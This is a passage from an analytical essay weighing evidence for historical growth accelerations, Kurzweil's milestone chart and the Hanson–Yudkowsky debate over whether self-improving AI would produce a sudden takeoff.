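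The model also does poorly outside the series that Roodman prefers. When it is fitted to income per head, the typical simulated economy explodes by 6600 BC. When it is fitted to output since 1 million BC, it implies that about 98% of possible human histories never take off. Either we were very lucky, or the same equation can't describe both the Stone Age and the present. Roodman thinks the model is surely incomplete, and he prefers to start after language appeared.

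### Why the loop broke

Part of the recent slowdown has a fairly clear cause. The loop depends on extra output leading to more people, and in the twentieth century extra output stopped having that effect.

In Kremer's fuller model, the feedback between population and technology weakens itself. Technology improves faster as the population grows, but people can only have children so fast, so output eventually outgrows population and income per head rises. At first, higher income keeps more children alive, but beyond some level people have fewer children. Higher wages make the time spent raising a child more expensive, and parents put more into each child's education. The acceleration therefore ends because of rising income, without any famine or shortage of land.

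World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. When Roodman fits his model to population alone, the median date it gives for an explosion moves to 2175.

Output has slowed less than population, partly because poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones. But if ideas come from people, slower population growth should eventually slow technology too. Kremer uses a formula from the economist Charles Jones, in which technology's long-run growth rate is a fixed multiple of population growth. With Kremer's figures the multiple is 2, so a population growing at 1% a year supports technological growth of 2% a year. If population stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero.

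### Would AI workers restore the loop?

AI could repair the broken link, because a society can use its output to build more computers, even though it can't directly produce more adults. If AI systems can do people's work, including research, more output pays for more AI workers, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. Tom Davidson made this case at length in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Summarising the report in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky writes that most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if AI takes over both research and the production of goods. He thinks automating research alone would probably be enough.

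One objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that American research has needed more and more effort to maintain the same rate of progress. If each advance makes the next one much harder, adding researchers may only keep growth from falling.

Roodman's equations show how much this matters. Let θ (theta) be the share of production that comes from inputs a society can buy more of with its own output. Let *d* measure how quickly research gets harder, so that doubling the level of technology divides the progress from a given effort by 2^*d*, in percentage terms and after allowing for the extra output that the better technology brings. Each advance in technology makes society richer, which lets it buy more inputs, and these in turn pay for more research. It follows that growth keeps speeding up only if

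θ / (1 − θ) > *d*

Roodman adapts Bloom's figures to his own model and gets a *d* of about 3. In his illustrative economy, equipment has a share of 0.3. If a society can buy more equipment but not more workers, the left-hand side is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.4, which is far below 3, so growth doesn't take off. If it can also buy more workers and skills, the combined share is 0.9 and the left-hand side is 9, well above 3. Growth takes off when the combined share is above three-quarters.

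So diminishing returns to research are a good reason to doubt that growth will explode while people do most of the work, but a much weaker one if AI can do nearly all of it. The disagreement is then about how much of the economy AI can take over.

Roodman's equations leave out bottlenecks, because they assume that plenty of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. But suppose that AI does nine-tenths of the tasks in an economy at almost no cost, that people must do the remaining tenth, and that every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. Moving everyone to the remaining tenth would raise output tenfold, an enormous increase, but only once. Rules requiring a person to do certain jobs could limit growth in the same way, and so could the time it takes to build power stations and chip factories or to run medical trials.

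Real production lies somewhere between these cases, and people can often redesign a process to avoid its slowest step. Still, an economy where AI does 90% of the tasks could grow at a rate much closer to today's than to an explosion. The argument that AI would restore the loop doesn't depend on whether the loop drove growth in the Stone Age. It is strong for AI that can do practically everything, but it weakens quickly as the number of exceptions grows.

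### Are the ancient data good enough?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on long-run risks from AI, argues in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020) that the evidence for a smooth acceleration before the industrial revolution is close to worthless. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the early figures that Kremer and Roodman use, joked that they had "not often" just pulled numbers out of the sky.

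The evidence that growth sped up long before industry depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. In Kremer's table, population grew about 42-fold in 10,000 years, from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1. It then grew 2.5-fold in the next 1,500 years, a pace that would give about 450-fold growth over 10,000 years. But if the population in AD 1 was really 230 million, it grew 58-fold in the first period, and the pace of the second would give about 60-fold growth over 10,000 years, so the acceleration almost disappears. That takes an error of about 35% in one figure, and Roodman himself uses an uncertainty of 75% either way for that year.

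Garfinkel also fitted an accelerating curve to only the population figures up to 1700. The exponent, which corresponds to Roodman's *B*, came out between −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes 0, which would mean steady exponential growth. Estimates that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to population often show isolated bursts of growth in particular regions. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that these estimates are almost uninformative.

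Like most economic historians, he thinks something changed around the industrial revolution itself. The historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade pushed up wages in England while coal there was unusually cheap, which made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour. If population size were the main cause, the industrial revolution would more likely have started in China, which had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and similar technology. Population also doesn't explain why South Korea's economy has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's.

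Roodman replied in a comment on the essay that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy, which means a *B* of 1, but any *B* above 0 leads to infinity. He also objected that critics rarely state how large the random errors in their preferred account may be. Unless they do, almost any account fits the data, because whatever it gets wrong can be attributed to random error. He added that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, so a larger population may also try more ways of organising itself.

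Garfinkel accepted the first two points. On the third, he still doubts that institutions improve mainly because more people have more ideas. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth sped up in episodes, but he knows of no simple theory that would predict them.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve in the same discussion. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration, but said losing them removes only one piece of evidence. Growth plainly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and was plainly faster in the farming era than before it. A curve with a few adjustable numbers fits both changes, while a series of separate modes needs more numbers and fits the centuries since 1500 badly.

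Roodman tested how errors in the early data would affect his forecast. He raised all the early figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, and then lowered them by the same factors. The predicted date of the explosion moved only to 2043 or 2050. The forecast is robust to such errors, but this also suggests that the ancient figures contribute little to it. The date depends mostly on data from the last few centuries, when everyone agrees that growth accelerated, and a single transition could have produced that acceleration.

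I think the data alone don't prove the smooth curve before 1500, and present methods probably can't. The feedback loop, in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas support more people, very likely existed, because the history of the separated regions is hard to explain without something like it. It is much less certain that this loop was the main force behind the industrial revolution.

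### What the choice changes

Karnofsky thinks the case for a coming explosion would be somewhat weaker if history were not one smooth acceleration, but would survive. In his view, extending a single accelerating curve gives explosive growth this century, and Hanson's method, which treats history as a series of growth modes, gives something similar, perhaps a few decades later. Garfinkel partly agrees. He thinks that even if growth has jumped only twice, a simple extrapolation could put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions, though it gives no date.

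Whether the record shows one smooth acceleration or a series of separate growth modes affects how we should interpret slow growth today. If growth has followed one smooth curve, the growth rate should be rising now, so decades of slow growth are evidence that the feedback loop behind the acceleration has stopped. If there are separate modes, a long steady stretch is normal, and slow growth in 2026 is almost no evidence about whether a jump is near.

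The choice of description also affects what we need to find out about AI. If the loop explains the acceleration, we can ask whether AI workers would replace the missing people, and test this by measuring how much work AI does and how much it speeds up research. The modes have no agreed cause, so all we can take from them is a count of past jumps.

If there was only one curve, farming and industry were two stretches of the same explosion, which either ended or paused in the 1960s. It would then be meaningless to count them as two earlier explosions that make a third less surprising.

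## Are past singularities an effect of looking back?

Many claims about past singularities rest on lists of important events, which are more subjective than population estimates. Historians may get the population of AD 1 wrong, but there was a true figure. Lists of important events usually grow denser towards the present. That could be because history has sped up, or because people know more about recent events and care more about them.

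### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

The best-known list of this kind, a chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The gaps range from two billion years, between the origin of life and cells with nuclei, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence of continual acceleration.

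The line means that the gap after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the time from that event to the present. The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected most of the data, combined 302 events into 28 "canonical milestones" and measured how long before the year 2000 each one occurred. The table shows some of the milestones listed in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012).

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of the distance |
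|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| First stone tools, spoken language | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Writing, the wheel | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Steam engine | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Radio, cars, modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |

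On average, each of the 28 milestones is a little less than half as far from 2000 as the one before it.

Kurzweil says the line does not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen different lists produce it, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

### Where the lists came from

Modis, one of Kurzweil's harshest critics, knows first-hand how weak the data are because he supplied some of them. According to *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), one of Kurzweil's fifteen lists consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another reached him without dates, so he added them himself. He based both the guesses and the dates partly on the other lists. A biology professor had posted another list online as a class assignment. The fifteenth was an average Modis had made of thirteen of the others.

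The lists also differ on basic facts. One dates the invention of writing to 5,000 years ago and another to 40,000 years ago, presumably because the second list counts cave art as writing. Kurzweil treats such differences as noise around a clear trend. That would be reasonable if the lists' errors were independent, but the compilers all looked back from roughly the same date, so they may share a bias.

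Sagan's list shows how the bias can arise. It is the only one that covers the whole period from the Big Bang onwards and came with its own dates. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a calendar year, in which a day stands for about 40 million years and a second for about 475 years. In Kurzweil's data, from the first worms to the first mammals, Sagan's events are about 40 million years apart. From the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the Renaissance, they are 400 to 500 years apart. The gaps don't shrink within either stretch. They match the units of the calendar, and the apparent speed-up between the two stretches comes largely from Sagan's switch from days to seconds.

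The lists also narrow in subject. After the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, Modis's milestones follow primates, then apes, then humans, and finally inventions. They leave out the spread of grasses over much of the Earth in the same period. People who list milestones in their own ancestry will naturally find more to include as they get closer to themselves.

### How memory alone can produce a straight line

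Imagine a town where one important thing has happened every year for 1,024 years, such as a flood, a new bridge or a famous trial. The town's history has not sped up. Its chronicler wants a short list and remembers recent events in finer detail, so the list includes one event from 1,024 years ago, one from 512, one from 256 and so on.

| Event on the list | Years to the next event on the list | Events left out in between |
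|---|---|---|
| 1,024 years ago | 512 | 511 |
| 512 years ago | 256 | 255 |
| 256 years ago | 128 | 127 |
| … | … | … |
| 4 years ago | 2 | 1 |
| 2 years ago | 1 | 0 |

The gap between each event and the next is half the event's distance from the present, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A chronicler with the same habits who lived 300 years earlier would have drawn the same line, ending in their own time.

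A looser rule also gives a straight line. If an event twice as old is half as likely to make the list, the expected gap between listed events grows in proportion to their age.

Modis raises this possibility himself in an afterthought. Someone had told him he should have counted Facebook as a milestone because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He concluded that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern.

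A world that really sped up could also give the same chart, so we cannot tell from the straight line whether memory produced it or change really sped up.

### A singularity that is always near

Kevin Kelly makes a different objection, about the shape of the curve. In his 2006 essay for The Technium, he argues that exponential growth has no special point, so a singularity will seem near to anyone who plots it, at any date. Suppose something doubles every ten years, and we draw a chart of the last century that just fits the page. Growth in the final decade takes up half the height of the chart, while everything up to fifty years ago lies in the bottom 3%, so the curve seems to be shooting upwards now. If we redraw the chart to fit the page thirty years later, today's steep section will look almost flat.

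Modis makes the same point about the "knee" at which Kurzweil says an exponential becomes explosive. He draws the same curve four times and moves the knee from time 70 to time 7 just by changing the vertical scale.

Kelly also uses an extended version of Kurzweil's chart. The blogger Kevin Drum had noticed that the original stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In a post for the Washington Monthly, Drum (2005) continued the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but wanted to know why the Singularity was still forty years away if the chart implied it was imminent.

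In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil called extending such a line "utterly invalid". A logarithmic time axis shows ten years ago, one year ago and a tenth of a year ago, but it never reaches the present, let alone the future. Kurzweil said the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. For forecasts he preferred an ordinary time axis and a measured quantity, such as how long people took to adopt the telephone, television and mobile phones.

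This is a good reason not to use the chart for forecasting, but it does not answer Drum, who extended the line only to a date already past. If the pattern was real, it should have held between 1975 and 2005. Those thirty years should have contained about seven more events as important as the steam engine, based on the average spacing of Modis's milestones. Perhaps people need time to recognise a milestone, but then the recent end of the chart depends on hindsight too.

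Kurzweil's other reply to Kelly is stronger. He agrees that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but by a singularity he means a horizon rather than an infinity, so a smooth curve can produce one by passing a level that matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network doubled from 10 million to 20 million, and it changed ordinary life. The two doublings look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second mattered more because the network was by then much larger relative to the world's population, which the curve does not show.

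So Kelly's argument shows that an exponential curve cannot supply a date for a singularity by itself. It leaves open whether something else can.

### When a curve does pick out a date

The milestone chart shows hyperbolic growth, as *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* points out, although Kelly and Kurzweil both describe it as exponential. If the gap after each event is half the event's distance from the present, milestones arrive at a rate of two divided by that distance. The rate is 2 per century at a distance of 100 years and 20 per century at a distance of 10. Unlike an exponential, the equation for hyperbolic growth goes to infinity at a particular date. A few pages after the chart, Kurzweil draws the curve *y* = 1/*x* as his example of a mathematical singularity, but he doesn't mention that his milestones follow the same curve.

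Observers at different times should therefore agree on the date. Suppose milestones fall in the years 400, 1200, 1600, 1800 and 1900, so that each gap is half the one before. At any milestone, all the gaps still to come add up to the length of the most recent gap. Someone in 1600 would therefore add 400 years and predict 2000, and someone in 1900 would add 100 years and predict the same date. The town's chroniclers would never agree, because each would find that everything converges on their own present.

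Applied to Modis's milestones, the same rule gives 2362 for an observer at the time of the printing press, 2093 at the steam engine, 2023 in 1900, 2000 in 1950 and 2040 in 1995. These dates vary, but they do not simply track the observer's date. Kelly says that if Benjamin Franklin (who died in 1790) had drawn the graph in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. Modis's milestones would not have given that result, because the most recent complete gap between them was still 316 years long. Franklin would have got it only by adding events from his own lifetime, such as the lightning rod and the hot-air balloon.

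The crowding of milestones towards the present is weak evidence of a real acceleration, because people living around 2000 chose the milestones. A fair test would use lists that people made in 1800 or 1900. If the milestones in those lists also crowd towards the date when each list was made, memory explains most of the crowding. If the gaps between milestones instead stop shrinking at a century or more, the later crowding is more likely to be real.

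The older milestones don't help fix the date either, because moving the end of the curve from 2000 to 2045 changes its distance from the invention of writing by less than 1%. Only the last few milestones have much influence, and hindsight distorts those most. Even with measured data, a hyperbola may not fit. The blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fitted one to each of five measures of AI progress and found that only one measure actually curved towards a date.

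Modis turned his milestones into a forecast. He assumed that they were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means a larger change. He then fitted two curves to the changes. In the first, the change per milestone keeps growing exponentially, which implies new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. The second is an S-curve, in which growth slows as it nears a ceiling. It puts the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, and the peak rate of change in the 1990s.

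The first forecast failed because change did not become infinite. But that is little evidence for the second, which Modis admits fitted only slightly better. If the chatbots of 2022 count as the next milestone, they came 27 years after Modis's last one, roughly midway between the first curve's 14 years and the second's 38. Deciding whether they belong on the list again requires people to judge events they have just lived through.

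Modis is right that growth cannot continue forever, but we can know that without knowing where the limit is. In the same 2012 chapter, he thought the internet boom was over and expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at a third of the population. A decade later, most people in the world were online.

### Would the people living through it notice?

Kelly's remaining argument is that the people who acquired writing, like the first speakers, never noticed a singularity. He retells a story about some cavemen chatting round a fire. When one announces that they are talking, another asks what he means and whether he has finished with that bone.

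Nobody knows what the first people to use language noticed about it, but people certainly noticed writing once they had it. Homer treated it as sinister, and Plato had Socrates warn that it would weaken memory.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) gives a more exact version of the argument by imagining a society of software minds in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing. A thousandfold speed-up lets them live a year in about nine hours of real time, but it still feels like a year to them. They could detect the change only by observing the real world, which would seem to have slowed down.

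Humans outside the simulation could at first record events in it and replay them slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who cannot decode it. So neither those inside nor those outside would experience an intelligence explosion, and Hutter asks in what sense one would have happened.

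Extra computing power could instead add minds without making any of them faster. A society that grew this way might invent more each year, and might even count as more intelligent as a whole, although none of its members would feel cleverer. This is closer to what happened when human populations grew.

Hutter wrote about software, and his main argument does not carry over well to history, because people never sped up along with their surroundings. A human lifetime stays roughly the same length, so growth can be measured against it. At Robin Hanson's doubling time for hunting societies, output grows by about 0.02% in sixty years. At his doubling time for farming, it grows by about 5%, which nobody would notice among good and bad harvests. At today's doubling time of 22 years, it grows more than sixfold.

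Kelly is therefore probably right about farming, which was an enormous acceleration that no farmer could have felt. But he is wrong about industry, since anyone who grew old in an industrial country could see that the world had changed. The farming case also suggests that not feeling any upheaval is poor evidence that nothing unusual is happening.

People outside the change experienced it differently. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which uses a fixed amount of matter more efficiently, from an outward one, which takes over more and more matter. Outsiders can watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, but they have to compete with an outward one for resources. Farming and industry both spread outwards, and the hunter-gatherers who lost their land to them knew at the time that something had happened.

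### Which claims survive

The claim that growth sped up is the least vulnerable to these objections, because it rests on quantities that do not depend on what anyone finds memorable. The rise in world population from under a billion to over 8 billion, for example, is not an effect of historians paying more attention to recent people. The acceleration since 1500 also does not depend on the poor estimates for ancient times.

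Measured output series can still be biased toward the recent past. DeLong's adjustment for new kinds of goods covers only the years since 1800, so it leaves out the first pots, cloth and bread. Even without that adjustment, output now doubles about forty times as fast as it did in Hanson's farming era, so industry remains a real break in growth on any reasonable version of the figures.

Claims about new collective units also survive, for a different reason. When Kelly republished his essay in 2026, a reader objected that a phase transition is a change in the rules by which things are organised, which can happen suddenly even while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Kelly agreed, pleaded "guilty" to having confused such transitions with explosive growth, and said that a phase transition could come "any day now". If writing allowed states to do things that no group of speakers could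 do, that would be true however growth is plotted. But the claim needs more evidence than writing's place on a list of milestones.

The horizon claim is weaker, because every generation finds its own future hard to see and its recent past full of turning points. Claims that a feedback loop made new media arrive ever faster are also weak if they rely on the dates alone, because the town chronicler's memory would produce the same shrinking gaps. The time between writing and the printing press is roughly nine-tenths of the time from writing to the present, and the time between the press and computer networks is a similar share of the time since the press.

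## Is self-improving AI the same kind of event as farming or writing?

Farming and industry raised the pace of growth, but that helps us predict AI only if AI is the same sort of event. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared at the time. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and expected its effects to be enormous. They disagreed about how likely a single AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

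### Choosing the comparison

Hanson starts from the premise that whether two things are alike depends on what we want to know about them. We need a hammer's length and the weight of its head to work out how hard it will hit, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A mask might resemble the hammer as a wall decoration but not as a tool for hitting.

Hanson thinks the features that matter for predicting growth are ones economists already study. He describes Yudkowsky as expecting a largely self-contained system, whose abilities depend mainly on what it knows, to speed up suddenly when a new feedback channel opens. Hanson thinks the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar to this in the ways that matter. Thousands of researchers have spent decades testing growth economics concepts on systems like these, whereas Yudkowsky relied on concepts he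 had largely worked out himself. Hanson's rule is to test new ideas on nearby, well-understood cases before applying them to distant ones.

Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of the word "singularity" for both these past events and an AI that improves itself. He argued that anyone who groups them together has almost assumed that they will behave alike. He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We can observe that other people who drank it died, or we can work out what the poison does to nerves and muscles. He trusted the second way for new events because it would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

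Predicting from past cases works very well when the cases are much alike. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. A forecaster who looked only at their record would have been right. Farming, industry and AI have far less in common than student essays do.

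People also choose different reference classes and get different answers, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". Hanson groups AI with past economic speed-ups and predicts another. Yudkowsky would rather drop the comparisons and reason about causes. If he had to choose a class, he would group AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that forecasts based on the recent past will be far too cautious. Another blogger grouped the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that none of them had ever come true.

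Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, supports this with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the American central bank tried to exploit this pattern, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the pattern shifted. Yudkowsky thinks the same could happen to Moore's law, the regular increase in the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which has held while human engineers designed the chips. Engineers who thought a million times faster could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips.

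This is a good reason not to extend a trend past the point where its cause changes, but it doesn't show how large the change will be. Hanson was also less confident in his trend than the objection suggests, since he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky then asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. This concession matters because humans are on Hanson's own list, and AI might be as new as they were. But it does little to support Yudkowsky's method, since most new theories about early humans would also have been wrong, and observers could not have told which were right.

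### An improver that improves itself

Yudkowsky treats AI separately mainly because he distinguishes the process that does the improving from the thing it improves. Natural selection produces better cats, but those cats don't change how natural selection works. There are a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed the process by letting it combine genes from two parents.

People used their brains to invent farming, writing and science, and each of these helped human brains do more. Farming fed more people, writing let them store information reliably outside their heads, and science gave them ways to check their guesses. But people today have the same brain parts as the first farmers, and Yudkowsky points out that essentially the same kind of brain produced all known technology. He accepts that humans may have evolved slightly in the past ten thousand years, but not enough to produce a new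 brain design. Learning to read does change connections in the reader's brain, but the reader's children don't inherit those changes and have to learn to read themselves.

He thinks people overlook how much the brain contributes because they can't observe it working. For example, "Test your ideas by experiment" is powerful advice for a person but useless to a chimpanzee.

Unlike a human scientist, a self-improving AI could build its discoveries into itself. Suppose its programmers ask it to find a better procedure for storing its memories. At first this is a problem like any other, such as writing a program to play chess. But when the AI has solved it, it can install the new procedure in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

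| Level | In human history | In a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| What designs the mind | Natural selection | Programmers at first, then the AI |
| What does the thinking | The brain's circuits | The AI's algorithms |
| What guides the thinking | Science and mathematics | Science, mathematics and the AI's own methods |
| What the thinking is about | Crops, bridges, machines | All of these, and the AI's own algorithms |

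In the AI column, work at the bottom level can change the top level. Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner of a $100 bond that pays 10% a year spends the interest, the gain grows linearly and reaches $500 after fifty years. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the gain grows exponentially and reaches about $11,600 in the same time.

People already use knowledge to gain more knowledge, so Yudkowsky thinks progress with unchanged brains has been exponential or slightly faster. If the brain could improve too, he expects the added feedback loop to speed up growth again. He doesn't expect a real AI to grow as smoothly as a bond earning compound interest, because each improvement would be a new discovery rather than a regular payment.

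He predicts that a self-improving AI will either get stuck after a few changes because it is too weak, or improve explosively because it is strong enough for each change to lead to more. It would progress at a comfortable human pace only if improvements got harder to find at exactly the right rate.

Hanson compares this to dividing all possible sales forecasts into slow and explosive ones, then promising investors billions because explosive sales are possible. Few million-dollar investments return billions, no matter how many models allow it. Yudkowsky answered that companies such as Microsoft and Google do exist. Hanson agreed that explosions sometimes happen, but said that finding models in which they happen is little evidence that this one will.

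A self-sustaining loop can still be slow. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. Some of these appeared only after a delay, so the number of neutrons took two minutes to double. Yudkowsky notes that without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. Training new AI systems, running experiments and building chip factories also take time, so even an AI that can redesign itself may not be able to do so in weeks.

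### Do deeper changes raise growth more?

In the post "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how deeply they change the process of improvement. Natural selection, brains with culture, and AI that can fully redesign itself rank highest because each is a new kind of improver. Changes to how an existing improver works, such as cells and sex in biology or writing and science in human history, come second. Ordinary inventions come last. If this ranking determines growth, the deepest changes should have produced by far the largest speed-ups.

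Hanson found little sign of this. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record between 3.8 billion and 600 million years ago. At most two belonged to the middle rank, and none to the top. Humans, farming and industry each seem to have raised growth by a similar factor when they arrived, although only humans were a new kind of improver. Hanson also doubted that scientific thinking caused the industrial revolution, because it had appeared in many earlier societies without much effect.

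Yudkowsky's first reply was that growth is a poor measure of improvement. A new breed of wolf that hunts better but burns 10% more energy would replace the old breed, yet the same supply of rabbits would feed about 9% fewer wolves. Counting wolves would show a decline even though evolution had produced a better hunter. Better weapons could likewise be an advance in design and still reduce the human population.

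He also denied that he had ranked innovations so strictly. An ordinary invention can have huge effects if it makes many others possible, and deep changes are so rare that most of history consists of shallow ones. He argued that if improvers that could hardly change themselves achieved all this, one that could change itself completely should achieve much more.

Hanson asked why a deep change should speed up growth in future if deep changes and speed-ups had no clear connection in the past. I think Hanson's argument is stronger, because Yudkowsky cannot use sex and science as evidence that deep changes speed things up while also saying that the speed-up may not show in the record. But the record contains no improver that could redesign itself completely, so it isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky either.

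Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. Hanson was forecasting the effect of the next big innovation, whatever it turned out to be, while Yudkowsky thought no single forecast could cover all the possibilities. He could believe that the economy would double every seven years if the innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he saw no reason why an AI that rewrote itself should take as long as a month to double it. A one-month forecast would be much too fast for the drugs and probably much too slow for the AI.

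Hanson also doubted that an AI free to change itself would know which changes to make. In a later post he compared minds to cities. By one estimate, land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because so many people there benefit from being near one another. But nobody expects a theorist to design a city so much better that its builders take over the world, because cities work by getting thousands of details right. Hanson thinks minds are similar.

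His historical example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the mouse to the public in 1968. Engelbart planned for his team to build tools that would help it build better tools, and he foresaw much of what computers would do. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", since a mouse doesn't change its user's brain. Engelbart's case shows that good tools and foresight don't guarantee a runaway lead, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if his team members could also have improved their own minds.

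### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

The arrival of humans did involve a change in the brain. By Yudkowsky's figures, humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains roughly four times as large. But four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human, and no number of them could design a bridge.

Yudkowsky concludes from this that better minds are worth far more than extra minds, so an economic model will underestimate AI if it treats it as a larger workforce. Hanson, who had built such a model, replied that leaving something out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible.

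The second is that intelligence did not become rapidly harder to improve as it approached the human level. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky therefore sees no reason to expect a barrier just above human intelligence.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guesses that our ancestors became better at modelling other minds, which helped them model their own, which made language possible. In his account, language then brought politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He admits this is speculation about a single case. In the debate, he called the gap only a light suggestion that intelligence becomes far more powerful beyond some threshold.

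Paul Christiano offers a different explanation in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in their own environment, where being good at science or technology was of little use. So they may have been a few simple changes away from being much better at technology, and those changes came only when they became useful. Humans have a much smaller lead at the tasks for which evolution did select chimpanzees.

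AI developers, by contrast, want useful abilities at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements early. Christiano therefore expects more continuous progress. Similarly, someone who has studied French for ten years may not improve as much in a month as an adult who is just starting.

One could object that evolution always selects for reproductive success, which human intelligence has clearly brought. Christiano answers that evolution can't select for skills that won't matter until many generations later. It also works mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits everyone. His argument seems right about abilities that developers can measure and train for, but it is weaker for those they don't know how to measure, which might still improve suddenly.

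The AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI ability that outpaces safety measures. Pope points out that humans are the product of two learning processes. Evolution adjusts genes once per generation, while a brain learns throughout its life. In a generation of 25 years, the brain has nearly 800 million seconds to learn.

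Nearly all of that learning is lost when most animals die, as Yudkowsky also observes about cats. Once humans could pass on much of what they had learned, the results of the faster process began to accumulate. Pope argues that this is why humans advanced so suddenly.

AI has already had most of this benefit, because developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing and keep what it learns. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect AI to repeat the human jump. He still thinks AI could improve very fast by doing AI research or by seeking out training data that would give it new abilities, and neither possibility depends on what happened to our ancestors.

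The history of technology partly supports Pope. People had large brains long before they invented much, so a large brain was not enough. But chimpanzees raised in human homes had access to culture and never learned to talk or to build on human technology, so the brain had to change before culture could accumulate. Yudkowsky is therefore right that a change in the learner can matter enormously, but much of the effect of the change in the human brain came through culture, which AI already draws on.

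AI may still have something to gain from passing on knowledge. A human expert has to teach each student separately, and much of what the expert knows never gets written down. A copy of a trained AI has everything the original learned. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, made this point about emulated human brains. An owner could pay for one emulation to study a subject and then copy it. If AI systems learned from long experience and shared all of it by copying, they might get a second jump of the kind Pope describes.

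### When the tool does the reasoning

AI could differ from writing even if it never redesigned itself. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that earlier tools for thinking stored and spread thoughts but left the reasoning to people. They say AI agents are the first tools to offer a substitute for the reasoning itself. Someone who reads a medical textbook still has to diagnose the patient, but an AI agent may do that for them.

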